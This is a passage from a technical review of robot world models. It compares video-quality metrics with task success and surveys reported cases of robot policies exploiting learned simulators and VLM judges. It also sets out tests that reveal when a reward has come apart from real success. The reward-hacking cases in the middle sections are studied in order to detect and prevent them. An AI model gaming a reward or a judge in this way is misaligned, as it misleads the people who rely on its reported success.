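*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. It examines which world models can stand in for a real robot when testing a policy. A good world model should show the policy succeeding or failing as it would on the real robot.

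Their material came from a public challenge with more than 100 teams. They sampled 324,000 short segments in which a policy acted inside a team's world model, and chained the segments into complete attempts of about 20 to 30 each. People then scored the complete attempts, so the study rests on roughly 11,000 to 16,000 scored videos rather than 324,000. Three annotators scored each one by comparing it with the real run:

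| Score | Same outcome as the real run? | Quality of the video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | High |
| 2 | Yes | Low |
| 1 | No | High |
| 0 | No | Low |

A "high quality" score of 3 requires the robot's movements and the objects' positions, as well as the appearance, to match the real run.

Ma and colleagues correlated automatic video measures with this score across the submitted models. The average correlation was 0.78 for the measures they call visual fidelity, 0.71 for geometry and 0.59 for semantics (whether the video shows the right task).

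The 0.78 probably has little to do with matching frames. The paper's main text doesn't list the measures in the visual fidelity group, but they are most likely Image Quality, Aesthetic Quality and JEPA Similarity. The first version of the WorldArena benchmark groups these three under visual quality, and all three correlated strongly with the human score. Image Quality measures blur, noise and bad exposure, and Aesthetic Quality rates lighting and color. Neither uses the real video. JEPA Similarity does, but it compares the overall distribution of network features in generated and real videos instead of matching frame to frame. Ma and colleagues give no correlation for PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS.

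The human score awards two points for the right outcome and one for quality, which also explains part of the correlation. If outcome accuracy and quality were unrelated but varied equally from model to model, a perfect measure of quality would still correlate with the total score at 1/√5, or about 0.45. If quality varied twice as much as outcome accuracy, the correlation would be 0.71.

These figures don't account for the whole result. With equal variation, a perfect quality measure would reach 0.78 only if quality correlated with outcome accuracy at about 0.55. Models that generate cleaner video probably get the outcome right more often, but that correlation is likely lower than 0.78. Correlating each measure with the outcome alone would show how much lower.

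The paper ranks world models by their average on six video measures and doesn't use the human score. One of the six, Semantic Alignment, correlated with the human score at only 0.11. Ma and colleagues report that their own model leads the strongest general-purpose video model by 14.9% on this average. Its lead over the strongest model of any kind is 11.6%.

### How a still video earns a high score

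Background Consistency and Photometric Consistency correlated negatively with the human score (−0.45 and −0.42). Background Consistency compares the features of each frame with those of the first frame and the previous frame, while Photometric Consistency measures how stable textures are over time. A model that ignores the robot's actions and repeats its first frame produces a perfectly consistent video that is useless for judging a policy. Ma and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to a baseline of this kind.

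One model that generates still videos can reverse the correlation between consistency scores and human scores. In an invented example, ten models have consistency scores from 0.80 to 0.89 and human scores from 1.5 to 2.4, with a perfectly linear relationship and therefore a correlation of 1. Adding a model that generates still videos, with a consistency score of 1.0 and a human score of 0.5, changes the correlation to −0.42.

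This explanation is incomplete. As the paper defines them, both measures already penalize videos with little motion. Subject Consistency has the same penalty and also compares each frame with the first and previous frames, yet it was the best single predictor, at 0.88. It uses features from a different network, which may react more strongly when an object changes shape or disappears, but Ma and colleagues don't test this.

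Even when a video is compared with real frames, a PSNR of 20 dB doesn't prove that the model responds to actions. Suppose a fixed camera sees an arm that fills 3% of the picture, with a contrast of 0.4 against the background. If the video stays still while the real arm moves to a completely different part of the picture, 6% of the pixels are wrong by 0.4, so the mean squared error is 0.0096 and the PSNR is 20.2 dB. In Ma and colleagues' test of long videos, five general video models scored only 13 to 15 dB during the first eight seconds, though the test also included cameras on the robot's wrists, where a still picture would do worse.

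Contact was also hard to score. Ma and colleagues used a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to rate how realistic the contact between robot and objects looked, and its ratings correlated with human scores at −0.11. Its ratings of whether the video followed the instruction correlated at 0.84. A smaller test suggests that fine-tuning on human scores helps. A version of Qwen3-VL trained this way gave the same score from 0 to 3 as people on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos.

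### Weaker links in smaller studies

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 world models on 16 video measures and averaged the results into one score per model. The score correlated at 0.825 with people's ratings of the videos, but less well with two tests of usefulness in the RoboTwin simulator. One test trained the policy π₀.₅ on 25 generated trajectories per task, and the score's correlation with the policy's success was 0.600. The other turned the world model's predictions directly into robot actions, and the correlation was 0.360.

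The two usefulness tests covered only six models, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.600, and from about −0.6 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.360. Neither correlation can be distinguished from zero or from the other. The averaged score also measures accuracy poorly, because it includes beauty and the amount of motion, and only a few of its measures use the real video.

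RoboMaster had the lowest JEPA Similarity of all 14 models, yet a policy trained on its videos pressed a bell successfully 68% of the time, slightly more than the 66% for a policy trained on real data. On the other task, adjusting a bottle, a policy trained on RoboMaster's videos succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 77% for one trained on real data. A model's videos can evidently be good enough for one task and nearly useless for another, and a single picture score for the model can't show that difference.

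People rated videos from the commercial models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 highest, even for obeying physics. But these models scored about 0.12 for how closely the arm followed the real path, compared with 0.48 for Ctrl-World, a model built for robots. The comparison isn't quite fair because Ctrl-World receives the robot's actions, whereas the commercial models receive only a written instruction, which doesn't specify the exact path. Still, the results show that people can rate a video highly for physical realism even when its arm moves quite differently from the real one.

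Shang and colleagues also ran five policies of different skill inside two world models and compared the success rates with those in the physics simulator. Ctrl-World's success rates tracked the simulator's closely, while Cosmos-Predict 2.5's tracked them only weakly. Cosmos produced sharper images (Image Quality of 0.45 against 0.35), but Ctrl-World reproduced the arm's path much better. Both models consistently overestimated success. Ma and colleagues found the same overestimation in several challenge models, so a model may rank policies correctly and still overestimate how often they all succeed.

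*World-in-World*, a 2025 benchmark in which agents use world models to choose their actions, similarly found that good visual quality didn't guarantee success. How well the model responded to the agent's actions mattered more.

Two other studies do report PSNR and SSIM, but for only three models each. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) looked at world-action models, which generate both video and actions. Success on RoboTwin correlated at 0.558 with SSIM and 0.468 with PSNR. It also correlated at 0.680 with FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated frames are from those of real frames. Lower FID is better, so the models with worse frames by this measure tended to succeed more often.

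Three points can't support much of a conclusion. If two normally distributed quantities are unrelated, three pairs of values will still give a correlation of at least 0.558, positive or negative, about 62% of the time. The same caution applies to the measure Xie and colleagues propose instead, which tests whether scenes that are close together in a model's internal features also require similar robot movements. Its correlation with success was 0.999 on the same three models but 0.718 on a larger set of six.

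Jin and colleagues tested predictions of touch rather than sight. They extended three world models to predict images from touch sensors, trained a separate network for each model to turn its predictions into actions, and gave each system ten attempts at two simulated tasks. The contact timing score in the table measures how well the predicted contact covers the moments of real contact.

| World model | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Contact timing | HDMI plug inserted | Bottle lifted |
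|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 21.26 | 0.746 | 97.2% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Vidar | 13.97 | 0.278 | 95.3% | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genie Envisioner | 13.36 | 0.456 | 87.6% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Genie Envisioner had a clearly higher SSIM than Vidar, but it never inserted the plug in ten attempts, while Vidar inserted it in seven of ten. Even with so few attempts, two equally good systems would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Ranking the two systems by SSIM therefore gives the wrong order for this task.

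The result is weaker evidence about picture accuracy in general. PSNR ranks the three models in the same order as their success with the plug, and so does contact timing, which Jin and colleagues suggest as a better guide. But three models can be ordered in only six ways, so a measure has a one in six chance of matching that order by luck. All three systems failed every time with the bottle, and none of the measures predicted this. A policy without a world model lifted the bottle in eight attempts out of ten.

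### Experiments that change one thing at a time

World models differ in size, training data and design, so a correlation across them can't show that picture accuracy itself affects task success. Nilaksh and colleagues removed most of these differences by training several models on the same robot data with the same prediction network. Each model predicts the next frame in a compressed form and then decodes it into an image, and only the form of compression varied. Some models used encoders that had learned to reconstruct pixels, while others used semantic encoders, which had learned to recognize what is in an image.

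The reconstruction encoders did well on pixel-level scores. But when OpenVLA, a vision-language-action policy, acted inside the world models, vision-language judges rated 17% to 24% of its rollouts as successful with reconstruction encoders, compared with 21% to 36% with semantic encoders.

Those success rates are hard to interpret because they were measured in generated video. Each world model was tested with the same policy and starting frames, so the policy would have only one true success rate on a real robot, and the experiment doesn't compare the models' rates with it. A model that wrongly shows missed grasps as successes would also score higher. Other studies find that world models tend to be too optimistic, so a higher success rate in generated video isn't necessarily more accurate.

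A second test avoids this difficulty and is close to what a frame-matching reward does. Nilaksh and colleagues took two real frames from the same recording, searched for the actions whose predicted result best matched the later frame, and measured how far those actions were from the ones the robot had taken. If the distance is large, a policy that maximizes the match will learn the wrong movements.

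With frames four steps apart, the error in recovering the actions was 0.424 for V-JEPA 2.1, a semantic encoder, and between 0.543 and 0.661 for the three reconstruction encoders. Compressing the semantic features further raised V-JEPA 2.1's error to 0.548, slightly worse than the best reconstruction encoder's. Larger prediction networks narrowed the gap in the policy's imagined success, which Nilaksh and colleagues attribute to better images, but the reconstruction encoders still lagged in recovering the actions. Better images can therefore help a policy that relies on them without making the action with the best visual match any more likely to be the right one.

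The features used to compare images also matter in the real environment. Xie and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier benchmark of 14 pretrained image networks on 21 simulated tasks. In one part of the benchmark, policies learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the distance between the features of their own camera images and those of an expert's. Their success correlated at 0.774 with how well a network's features grouped scenes by the movements they called for. The correlation was also strong, at 0.677, when policies imitated only a few demonstrations, but it fell to 0.236 with the largest number of demonstrations. There was no positive correlation when policies learned from the ordinary task reward. Xie and colleagues conclude that this grouping matters when the learning method relies directly on the network's features, as it does with a feature-distance reward.

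Accurate prediction helps in some settings. Jin and colleagues tested an action network on adjusting a bottle in simulation. It succeeded 66% of the time when given the real future frames, 33% when given the same frames in shuffled order, and 32% when given no future frames. Even with the real frames, it failed about a third of the time. In a system like this, improving a world model's pictures can't fix failures that come from the network that chooses the actions.

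*RLVR-World* (2025) trains the world model itself for picture accuracy, using reinforcement learning with a reward for low LPIPS distance between predicted and real frames. The reward resembles VLA-RFT's, but it trains the simulator instead of the policy. This should help if LPIPS reflects the errors that decide the outcome. If LPIPS mostly reflects the background and the arm, training may improve those without correcting missed grasps. LPIPS could fall in either case because training optimizes it directly, so a separate test is needed, such as whether success rates inside the model have moved closer to those on a real robot.

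### Why the studies disagree

*A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (Tian, Finn and Wu, 2023) evaluates video models by how well robots can use them for control. According to Xie and colleagues, it found that better video quality went with better performance on some tasks but not on others.

One reason for the disagreement is the range of models tested. The challenge that Ma and colleagues analyzed included everything from still videos to accurate simulations, and almost any sensible measure can separate a collapsed video from a good one. Ranking models that are all fairly good is much harder, and a team choosing between two or three strong candidates has to do this. If a measure has a correlation of 0.78 across a wide range of models, the correlation falls to about 0.38 among models that vary only a third as much, assuming the scatter around the trend is the same everywhere.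 That is close to the 0.360 that Shang and colleagues found for planning, so the two results could reflect the same relationship.

The length of the video matters too. Ma and colleagues let several models generate 40 seconds of video, with each new piece continuing from the last, and measured PSNR along the way:

| Model | First 8 seconds | 16 to 24 seconds | Last 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 14.05 | 7.24 | 6.88 |
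| Wan 2.2 | 14.35 | 10.97 | 10.09 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 13.65 | 13.40 | 12.83 |
| Wan 2.1 | 14.46 | 13.63 | 13.37 |
| Wan 2.1 with added memory | 19.82 | 17.52 | 17.41 |

SVD starts slightly ahead of Cosmos in PSNR but ends 6 dB behind. A test on short clips would miss this gap, which matters for running a whole task inside the model. The early numbers are more relevant for a policy like VLA-RFT, whose rewards probably cover less than half a second before the model starts again from a real frame. The table contains only PSNR, so it doesn't show whether the early or late numbers predict task success.

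The measures also differ. Ma and colleagues' strongest predictors mostly assess whether a video looks clean, stable and three-dimensional, and several of them don't use the real video at all. PSNR and SSIM measure how closely each generated frame matches the real one. If the generated arm moves smoothly to the wrong cup, the video may look excellent but match badly. If the arm moves correctly but the whole picture is slightly shifted, the video will also match badly, even though it shows the right outcome.

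Finally, the studies define success differently. Ma and colleagues judge a model by whether it predicts the real outcome, including failure. Xie and colleagues measure whether the robot completes the task, as do the planning and touch tests. A model that always predicts success could be useful for planning, because it shows the robot what to aim for, but it would be a poor simulator, because every policy would receive the same reward.

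A world model used with a frame-matching reward should be judged by how well a policy performs after training inside it. Three of the world models that Jin and colleagues used for such training also have published picture scores on RoboTwin. After training with the goal-image reward, the policy from Ctrl-World pressed the bell 69.9% of the time, the one from Cosmos 63.1% and the one from IRASim 50.8%. JEPA Similarity ranks the models in the opposite order, at 0.919, 0.930 and 0.933, although these scores are so close that the order may mean little. Image Quality ranks Cosmos first. The accuracy of the arm's path correctly ranks Ctrl-World first but places IRASim ahead of Cosmos. None of these measures would have predicted the order of the policies' success rates, but three models are too few to rule any measure out, and the models' training data may have differed between the picture test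 and the policy training.

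## Reported cases of policies exploiting learned simulators

A policy trained in a world model that gets most outcomes right can still learn actions that fail, because training makes an action more likely whenever the model wrongly shows it succeeding. To detect this, researchers have to track the policy's score inside the model and its success outside it over the same training run, but few studies do both.

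### Nonsensical actions that scored well

The clearest report comes from *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), which compares a good world model with a poor one. The good model learned from 30 hours of robot "play", in which a robot worked largely unsupervised on tasks that a vision-language model proposed. The play included many missed grasps, slips and collisions. The poor model learned from human demonstrations, which mostly showed success.

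The policy was a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random noise and refines it into a sequence of actions. It had learned each task from 5 to 10 demonstrations. Reinforcement learning left this network unchanged and trained only a small second network that chose the starting noise. A learned reward model estimated how far the task had progressed, p̂, and the reward at each step was the increase in that estimate:

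rₜ = p̂(sₜ₊₁) − p̂(sₜ)

Over a whole attempt, these rewards add up to roughly the final estimate minus the first. The policy therefore gets the most reward by ending in a scene that the reward model scores as finished, whether or not that scene could really occur.

The two tasks were taking a carrot out of a bowl and folding a towel. Training in the play model raised success on the real robot by up to 65%. Training in the demonstration model helped less and became unstable. Real success fell as the policy exploited failures that the model showed as successes. In several runs with weaker world models, the policy partly collapsed into actions that were poor or nonsensical in reality but earned a high reward in the model.

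Yin and colleagues also report that these policies "often still transferred well to the real robot", which seems to contradict the fall in success. They attribute this to some model errors affecting only situations that never arise in reality. For example, if a model sometimes shows a carrot splitting in two when the gripper touches it, the policy may learn absurd behavior for handling two carrots, but it will never use that behavior on the real robot because the real carrot doesn't split. If the model instead shows the carrot rising when the gripper closes beside it, the policy may learn to close the gripper in the wrong place, which can make every real attempt fail.

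Long training was more harmful. The policy kept returning to a narrow set of imagined states with high rewards, so its score in the model rose while real success fell. Yin and colleagues recommend stopping early based on real trials, or penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point. They don't say how many runs went wrong. They also tested each checkpoint in only 20 real trials, so a drop of four successes between two checkpoints could easily be due to chance.

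Image scores did not reveal the problem. On recorded clips, the demonstration model had an LPIPS distance of 0.084 for successes and 0.080 for missed grasps, so its images of missed grasps were slightly more accurate by this measure. Yet the weaker models' most common error was to show a failure as a success. Missed grasps may be easier to generate because fewer objects move, in which case a good average score would hide the errors that matter.

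### Imagined success that ran ahead of real success

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked a policy's success during training in both a world model and LIBERO's physics simulator. The policy, OpenVLA-OFT, began with one demonstration for each LIBERO task. The reward was 1 if a small image classifier put the probability of success in a predicted frame at 50% or more, and 0 otherwise. The policy's success in the world model kept rising, while its success in the physics simulator lagged behind.

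The researchers then ran the partly trained policy in the simulator, collected 1,000 new trajectories and updated the world model with them. After the update, the two curves moved closer together. A comparison of several versions shows how much the mismatch had cost. The numbers are success rates in percent:

| Training | Spatial | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.6 | 36.4 | 50.0 |
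| World model trained on 1,500 trajectories from the starting policy | 75.4 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| World model trained on 2,500 trajectories from the starting policy | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.5 |
| World model trained on 1,500 from the starting policy and 1,000 from the partly trained one | 84.2 | 80.8 | 82.5 |

Updating the model improved the result by 5 points with the same number of trajectories. The smallest model, which the researchers never updated, still raised average success by about 26 points. In this case, the model's errors reduced the gain but didn't make the policy worse than it was at the start.

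Jiang and colleagues don't describe a particular trick that the policy learned in these runs, so their evidence of exploitation is less direct than PlayWorld's. They describe a growing mismatch, whereas a model that overestimated success equally for every policy would produce a roughly constant gap. The growth fits either a policy that is moving towards the model's errors or one that is simply moving away from the model's training data. *HaWMPO* (2026) addresses the same problem without new trajectories, by giving less weight to rollouts that a separate network scores as unreliable.

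The method also starts some rollouts from real frames shortly before the point where the policy usually fails. The model has to predict a long stretch of video when it starts from the first frame of a task, and its errors can build up into a false success. It is more likely to show the failure correctly when it starts just before it. Average success was 82.5% with these late starts and 79.7% without them. VLA-RFT also predicts only a short stretch from a real frame, which limits the build-up of errors, but its starting frames come from successful demonstrations, so the policy doesn't get the same practice at points of failure.

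### Short horizons and long ones

*WMPO* argues the opposite, that predicting only a short stretch is "prone to reward hacking". The paper uses this claim to support its design and doesn't report a policy that hacked its reward this way. The reasoning is that a reward for a short clip has to score an unfinished task. If the reward is given for bringing the gripper close to a cup, for example, a policy can collect it by hovering there.

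The method therefore generates complete attempts and uses a learned classifier to decide whether each one succeeded. The classifier slides an eight-frame window along the video and accepts the attempt if any window looks enough like the end of a successful one. A single misleading moment can therefore get a failed attempt accepted. A 200-frame video contains 193 windows. If each window in a failed attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of being mistaken for a success, about 18% of failed attempts would pass. The real figure would be lower because the classifier tends to make the same errors on overlapping windows, but a policy that learned to produce one misleading moment would pass every time.

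The classifier's F1 score was above 0.95 on every task. F1 combines the share of its success predictions that are correct with the share of actual successes it finds. *WMPO* presents this result as protection against reward hacking. The score suggests that the classifier is reliable on the kinds of attempts in the test, but training can produce new kinds.

The results don't suggest that the policy exploited the classifier, even though the method has no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 33.6% to 57.6%, and success on a real insertion task rose from 53% to 70% (30 trials). When Jiang and colleagues ran the same method on LIBERO's Long suite, starting from one demonstration per task, success stayed at 13.8%. On one of their two real robots, it added only three successes in 90 trials. They take the weak results as a sign that the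 world model was unreliable. The policy didn't necessarily exploit the model, though, since uninformative rewards would also prevent improvement.

### How often a model turns failure into success

*VLAW* measures the over-optimism of world models trained mostly on successes. The researchers replayed recorded actions from 50 clips in two versions of a world model and compared the simulated outcomes with the real ones. All the clips involved contact with objects, in tasks such as stacking blocks, scooping peanuts and wiping a whiteboard.

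| Data used to fine-tune the world model | Real successes shown as successes | Real failures shown as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
| Expert demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |

In the first version, 11 of the 39 apparent successes (28%) were actually failures. Such errors would matter a great deal in *VLAW*, where the policy learns by imitating imagined attempts that a VLM judge accepts. Even a judge that interpreted every video correctly would have accepted those 11, because the videos wrongly showed success.

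The researchers trained the policy with the second version of the model, so they didn't observe a policy exploiting the first. The policy's real success rate rose 39.2 points from its starting level, and 11.6 of those points came from the imagined attempts. The test included only 20 failures, so the second version's true error rate could still be as high as about 25%. Further training in the model would reward the remaining errors.

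### Videos that score well without doing the task

Training can also optimize the video model itself. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026), Li, Lin and colleagues (not the VLA-RFT team) trained video models to generate robot videos from a first frame and an instruction, with rewards from two general-purpose video judges, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. The rewards stayed within a narrow range and the videos barely improved.

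Inspection of individual videos revealed four recurring ways to score well without showing the task done properly. In some videos, blur, shadows or an obstruction hid errors, and one of these videos scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality. Others showed hardly any motion, simplified the background, or appeared to follow the instruction while breaking physical laws.

These examples show bad rewards more clearly than exploitation. The same video got only 0.35 for matching its instruction, and a video that broke physical laws got 3 out of 5 for physics but 1, the lowest score, for following the instruction. These scores partly reflected the problem, but when a reward adds them together, a high score for appearance can offset a low score for failing the task. Because the total reward hardly rose, it isn't clear that training made these faults more common.

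In a separate test, both judges gave positive scores to all 60 clips that showed a failure or hid the outcome. Every score on their 1-to-5 scale is positive, and GRPO uses only the differences between scores, so a judge that gave every failure 1 and every success 5 would also fail this test but would be an excellent reward. The team's own judge, which gives zero whenever it finds evidence of failure, gave positive scores to none of the clips with one underlying model and to three with another. The team had developed it on the same clips, and they didn't test whether the improved videos help to control a robot.

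### Replacing the reward with a judge

A vision-language model (VLM) judge can wrongly report success even when the simulator is exact. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained policies in ordinary physics simulators and rewarded them only when a VLM judge, Qwen3-VL, reported success. In one task, the robot had to pick up a nut and put it on a peg, but the judge often reported success as soon as the robot had picked up the nut. The reward rose steadily over five training runs, but the simulator's own record of true success showed that the policy never completed the task.

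The damage depends on how often the policy succeeds before training. On another task, moving a can, the judge reported success in 26.1% of clips in which the task was still unfinished. If it misjudged failed attempts at the same rate, only about 17% of rewarded attempts would be real successes for a policy that succeeded 5% of the time, so training would mostly reinforce failures that the judge mistook for successes. For a policy that succeeded 87% of the time, as VLA-RFT's starting policy did, about 96% would be real.

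Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the errors by having a second model rewrite the judge's instructions until the judge gave better answers on a few demonstrations. For the can, false reports of success fell from 26.1% to zero, although the judge now recognized only 68.8% of true successes. Policies trained with the new instructions did better in simulation and on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. Missed successes slow learning, but they don't reward the policy for failing. However, the only negative examples were the early parts of successful demonstrations. None showed a nut dropped beside the peg, so a policy might still find failures that the new instructions don't cover.

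### What these cases imply for frame matching

PlayWorld rewarded policies using a learned progress score, WoVR and WMPO used success classifiers, and the other three systems used judges based on vision-language models. None rewarded a policy for matching logged frames, so these cases are direct evidence about learned simulators and learned rewards, but only indirect evidence about frame matching.

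The evidence about simulators applies best to frame-matching rewards, because these also depend on generated frames. The evidence about the judges' errors applies less well. A policy that stopped after picking up the nut would lose reward under frame matching once the log showed the nut on the peg, provided the scored frames ran that far. A robot that hardly moved would also lose reward, because the arm in the log keeps moving. Frame matching is instead prone to missing errors in the object's position or state, because the object fills only a small share of the pixels.

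No published report seems to describe a policy exploiting a frame-matching reward. This absence is weak evidence that such rewards are safe, because few teams have trained policies with them. Li and colleagues trained VLA-RFT for only 400 steps, and PlayWorld's policies performed worse after prolonged training.

One of VLA-RFT's results may nevertheless reflect mild exploitation. When the reference was the real logged frames, success barely rose, perhaps because the policy learned to compensate for errors that exist only in the model. Random noise from the model's errors could explain the weak result equally well. Tracking reward and success during training would help distinguish the two explanations, because exploitation would raise the reward but not the success rate, whereas noise would mostly keep both from rising.

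Related methods reward a policy for matching an expert inside the world model's internal features instead of in images. *DITTO* (2023) introduced this reward for video games, and *LUMOS* (2025) and *DreamFormer* (2026) extended it to robots that follow instructions. *DITTO*'s reward at each step is

r = (s_E · s_π) / max(‖s_E‖, ‖s_π‖)²

where s_E is the expert's state and s_π the policy's, both as lists of features. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 only when the two are identical. With the dot product alone, a policy could earn more by reaching states with very large feature values. Here, a state that points in the right direction but is twice as long earns only 0.5. *LUMOS* reports that its policy, trained entirely inside the world model, worked in the real environment, so rewards of this kind don't inevitably lead to exploitation.

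Optimizing similarity to a goal can exploit errors in a world model, at least when the planner is free to try any action and the predicted outcome only has to resemble the goal. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often two standard planners, which search for actions predicted to end close to a goal, produce plans that score well only because of model errors. Limiting the size of the actions removed only some of these plans. The paper also cites earlier work in which planners improved their scores by moving outside the model's training data.

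### Whether staying close to the logs helps

A policy trained with a frame-matching reward has less freedom to exploit a learned simulator than a planner scored by a success classifier. The classifier may accept thousands of different videos, any of which could show a false success, whereas a frame-matching reward is high only if the whole video resembles one recording. If that recording is made by replaying logged actions in a deterministic model, the logged actions reproduce it exactly, so no exploit can score higher than they do, though one can come close.

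Such exploits are likely to occur close to the logged data, where the generated video looks familiar and sharp but may show the wrong outcome, as it did for 11 of the 20 failures in *VLAW*. Keeping a policy near the demonstrations rules out the nonsensical actions reported in *PlayWorld*, but the policy can still exploit near misses that the model shows as successes.

PlayWorld also shows that limiting a policy to familiar actions isn't enough to prevent exploitation. Its training changed only the starting noise, so the imitation-trained network could already produce every action, including the nonsensical ones. Because the restriction applied only to single actions, the policy could still reach unfamiliar scenes. A frame-matching reward discourages such scenes directly. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* proposes discouraging them by keeping the policy close to its starting point.

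Restrictions of this kind can also limit learning. *VLAW* reports that PlayWorld's noise-based method, applied to real attempts, brought only limited gains across five types of task. The paper suggests that choosing the noise without changing the policy itself may have left too little room to improve, but also notes that learning several tasks at once is harder.

More importantly, a policy that stays close to the logs doesn't learn to recover from mistakes. In one of *WMPO*'s tasks, the robot has to lower a square block with a hole onto a stick. When the block hit the stick off-center, the imitation-trained policy kept pushing down until time ran out. After training in the world model, the policy lifted the block, realigned it and tried again, although no demonstration had shown this. A frame-matching reward would probably have discouraged the retry, because the log shows the arm moving down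 at that moment, so a rollout that keeps pushing looks more like the log than one that lifts the block.

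## Tests that reveal a reward has come apart from success

A team could test the reward on the jammed block by starting two rollouts at the moment the block catches on the stick, having one keep pushing and the other lift and realign, and comparing their rewards. If the rollout that keeps pushing fails but earns more, training will probably teach the policy to keep pushing. A team can do the first four tests below before any training run, and the other three once training has started.

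### Ranking successes and failures from the same start

The team restores a few hundred starting states in a physics simulator, runs the imitation-trained policy several times from each and records which rollouts succeed. It computes the frame-matching reward the same way for every rollout, without using the success labels, which SRPO's benchmark did use. It then pairs each success with each failure from the same start and records which has the higher reward. If the reward didn't distinguish successes from failures, it would be higher for the success in 50% of pairs. On a real robot, someone has to put the objects back by hand, so the starts match only approximately.

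Pooling rollouts from different starts can give a very different answer, as in this invented example:

| | Successes | Reward of each success | Failures | Reward of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy start | 90 | −0.04 | 10 | −0.03 |
| Hard start | 10 | −0.12 | 90 | −0.11 |

These rollouts form 10,000 pairs of one success and one failure, and the success has the higher reward in 81% of them. In all of that 81%, the success comes from the easy start and the failure from the hard one. When both rollouts come from the same start, the failure always has the higher reward. GRPO compares only rollouts from the same start, so training on this reward would make failures more common from both starts.

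Pooling real data across tasks can have the same effect. *Event2Reward* (2026), a method for learning rewards from robot videos, uses a test set of 46 successes and 93 failures from ten tasks. Pooling them would give 4,278 pairs, but only 433 of these pair a success with a failure from the same task. The paper uses only those 433, and its model scored the success higher in 95% of them, averaged over the tasks. A test for GRPO would also have to pair attempts that have the same start.

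The size of the reward gap matters too. If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, its first effect on the success rate *p* at a given start is roughly proportional to

p(1 − p) · (mean reward of successes − mean reward of failures)

Suppose every success receives a reward of −0.21, while 90% of failures receive −0.22 and the other 10% receive −0.01. A success then scores higher than a failure in 90% of pairs, but failures have the higher average reward, −0.199, so training would lower the success rate. The same data also show how often a failure scores above its group's average and is therefore reinforced, a problem that *CoRPO* (2025) describes in language models.

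*CriticHack* sorts the starting policy's failures by type and flags any type that scores higher, on average, than the rollouts it could replace. This can catch a harmful type of failure that an overall figure hides. In its drawer task, the reward model scored the success higher in 85% of success-failure pairs overall, but in only 54% when the failed rollout had opened the wrong drawer. The overall figure stayed high because most failures were easier to tell from successes. In all nine studies, the check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would become more common than under a true success reward, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. The check needed 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. For frame matching, the failures to look for are rollouts that copy the logged arm movement but miss the object.

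A good policy may produce too few failures for this test. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) created more failures by altering the actions in successful demonstrations from a chosen moment, for example by loosening the grip, releasing early or tilting the wrist. They executed every altered version to check whether it failed, and in their held-out set from LIBERO's Goal suite, 1,196 of 1,680 altered replays still succeeded. Near misses made this way are hard to rank because they look so similar to successes. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a learned reward model, ranked over 80% of image pairs correctly across most of the range of reward differences, but did worse on the largest differences. Some of those pairs looked nearly the same, and the model couldn't identify the exact frame in which an object slipped from the gripper.

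When the reward covers only a short chunk, luck after the chunk limits the reward's score. Suppose the policy succeeds 95% of the time after one chunk and 85% after another. If it continues once from each and only one attempt succeeds, the successful attempt follows the better chunk 77% of the time. Even a perfect reward would therefore score only 77%, so the team should continue several times from each chunk.

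It also helps to run the test twice, once with frames from the physics simulator and once with frames from the world model. If the reward ranks rollouts well only on the simulator's frames, the world model is causing the problem. If it ranks them badly on both, the reward formula needs to change.

### Checking that the world model responds to actions

For each logged start, the team generates one video from the logged actions, one from altered actions and one from commands to stay still. It makes a fourth by repeating the first frame, then measures how far each video is from the real logged frames.

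A still video can score well because little changes in a short clip. In the earlier example, a still video scored 20.2 dB even though the arm moved to a completely different part of the picture. If the arm moved by only a tenth of its own width, the still video would score 30.2 dB. That is higher than the 25.23 dB of VLA-RFT's world model, so that score alone is not enough to show that the model responds to actions.

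A responsive model should match the logged frames clearly better than the still video does when it receives the logged actions, and its frames should differ more from the logged ones when the actions change. If the actions keep the robot still, the model should generate something close to the still video unless an object was already moving. A model that has learned mainly what successful demonstrations look like may show the arm reaching for the cup anyway.

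Random noise and the action format can both distort the comparison. Many world models start from random noise, so two videos may differ even with the same actions. *CAER* (2026), a training method for world models, keeps the noise and earlier frames fixed when it removes the action, so any change in the prediction comes from the action. The effect of setting an action to zero depends on the action format. In LIBERO, where most actions are displacements, zeros keep the arm where it is. In a model that takes absolute gripper positions, zeros would move the gripper, and keeping it still requires repeating its current position. *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (2026), which examines world models for navigation, warns that a model can follow actions well but score badly because the tester's action encoding differs from the model's.

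A model could show a large response to an action but the wrong one, such as moving the arm left when told to move right. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) therefore tests whether a model can distinguish two actions taken from the same starting point. Both actions are run in a simulator to get their real outcomes, and the model passes only if each predicted change matches the outcome of its own action better than the outcome of the other. A model that ignores the actions always fails, because it generates the same video for both, and that video can't match each outcome better than the other. Random guessing would pass a quarter of the time.

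The altered actions should include movements that an expert wouldn't make. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) tested six models trained on expert demonstrations, and all six performed worse on such movements, even though a robot could carry them out. Policies improved more with a model trained on a wider range of actions than with one trained on expert demonstrations, in simulation and on real robots.

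### Replaying real failures

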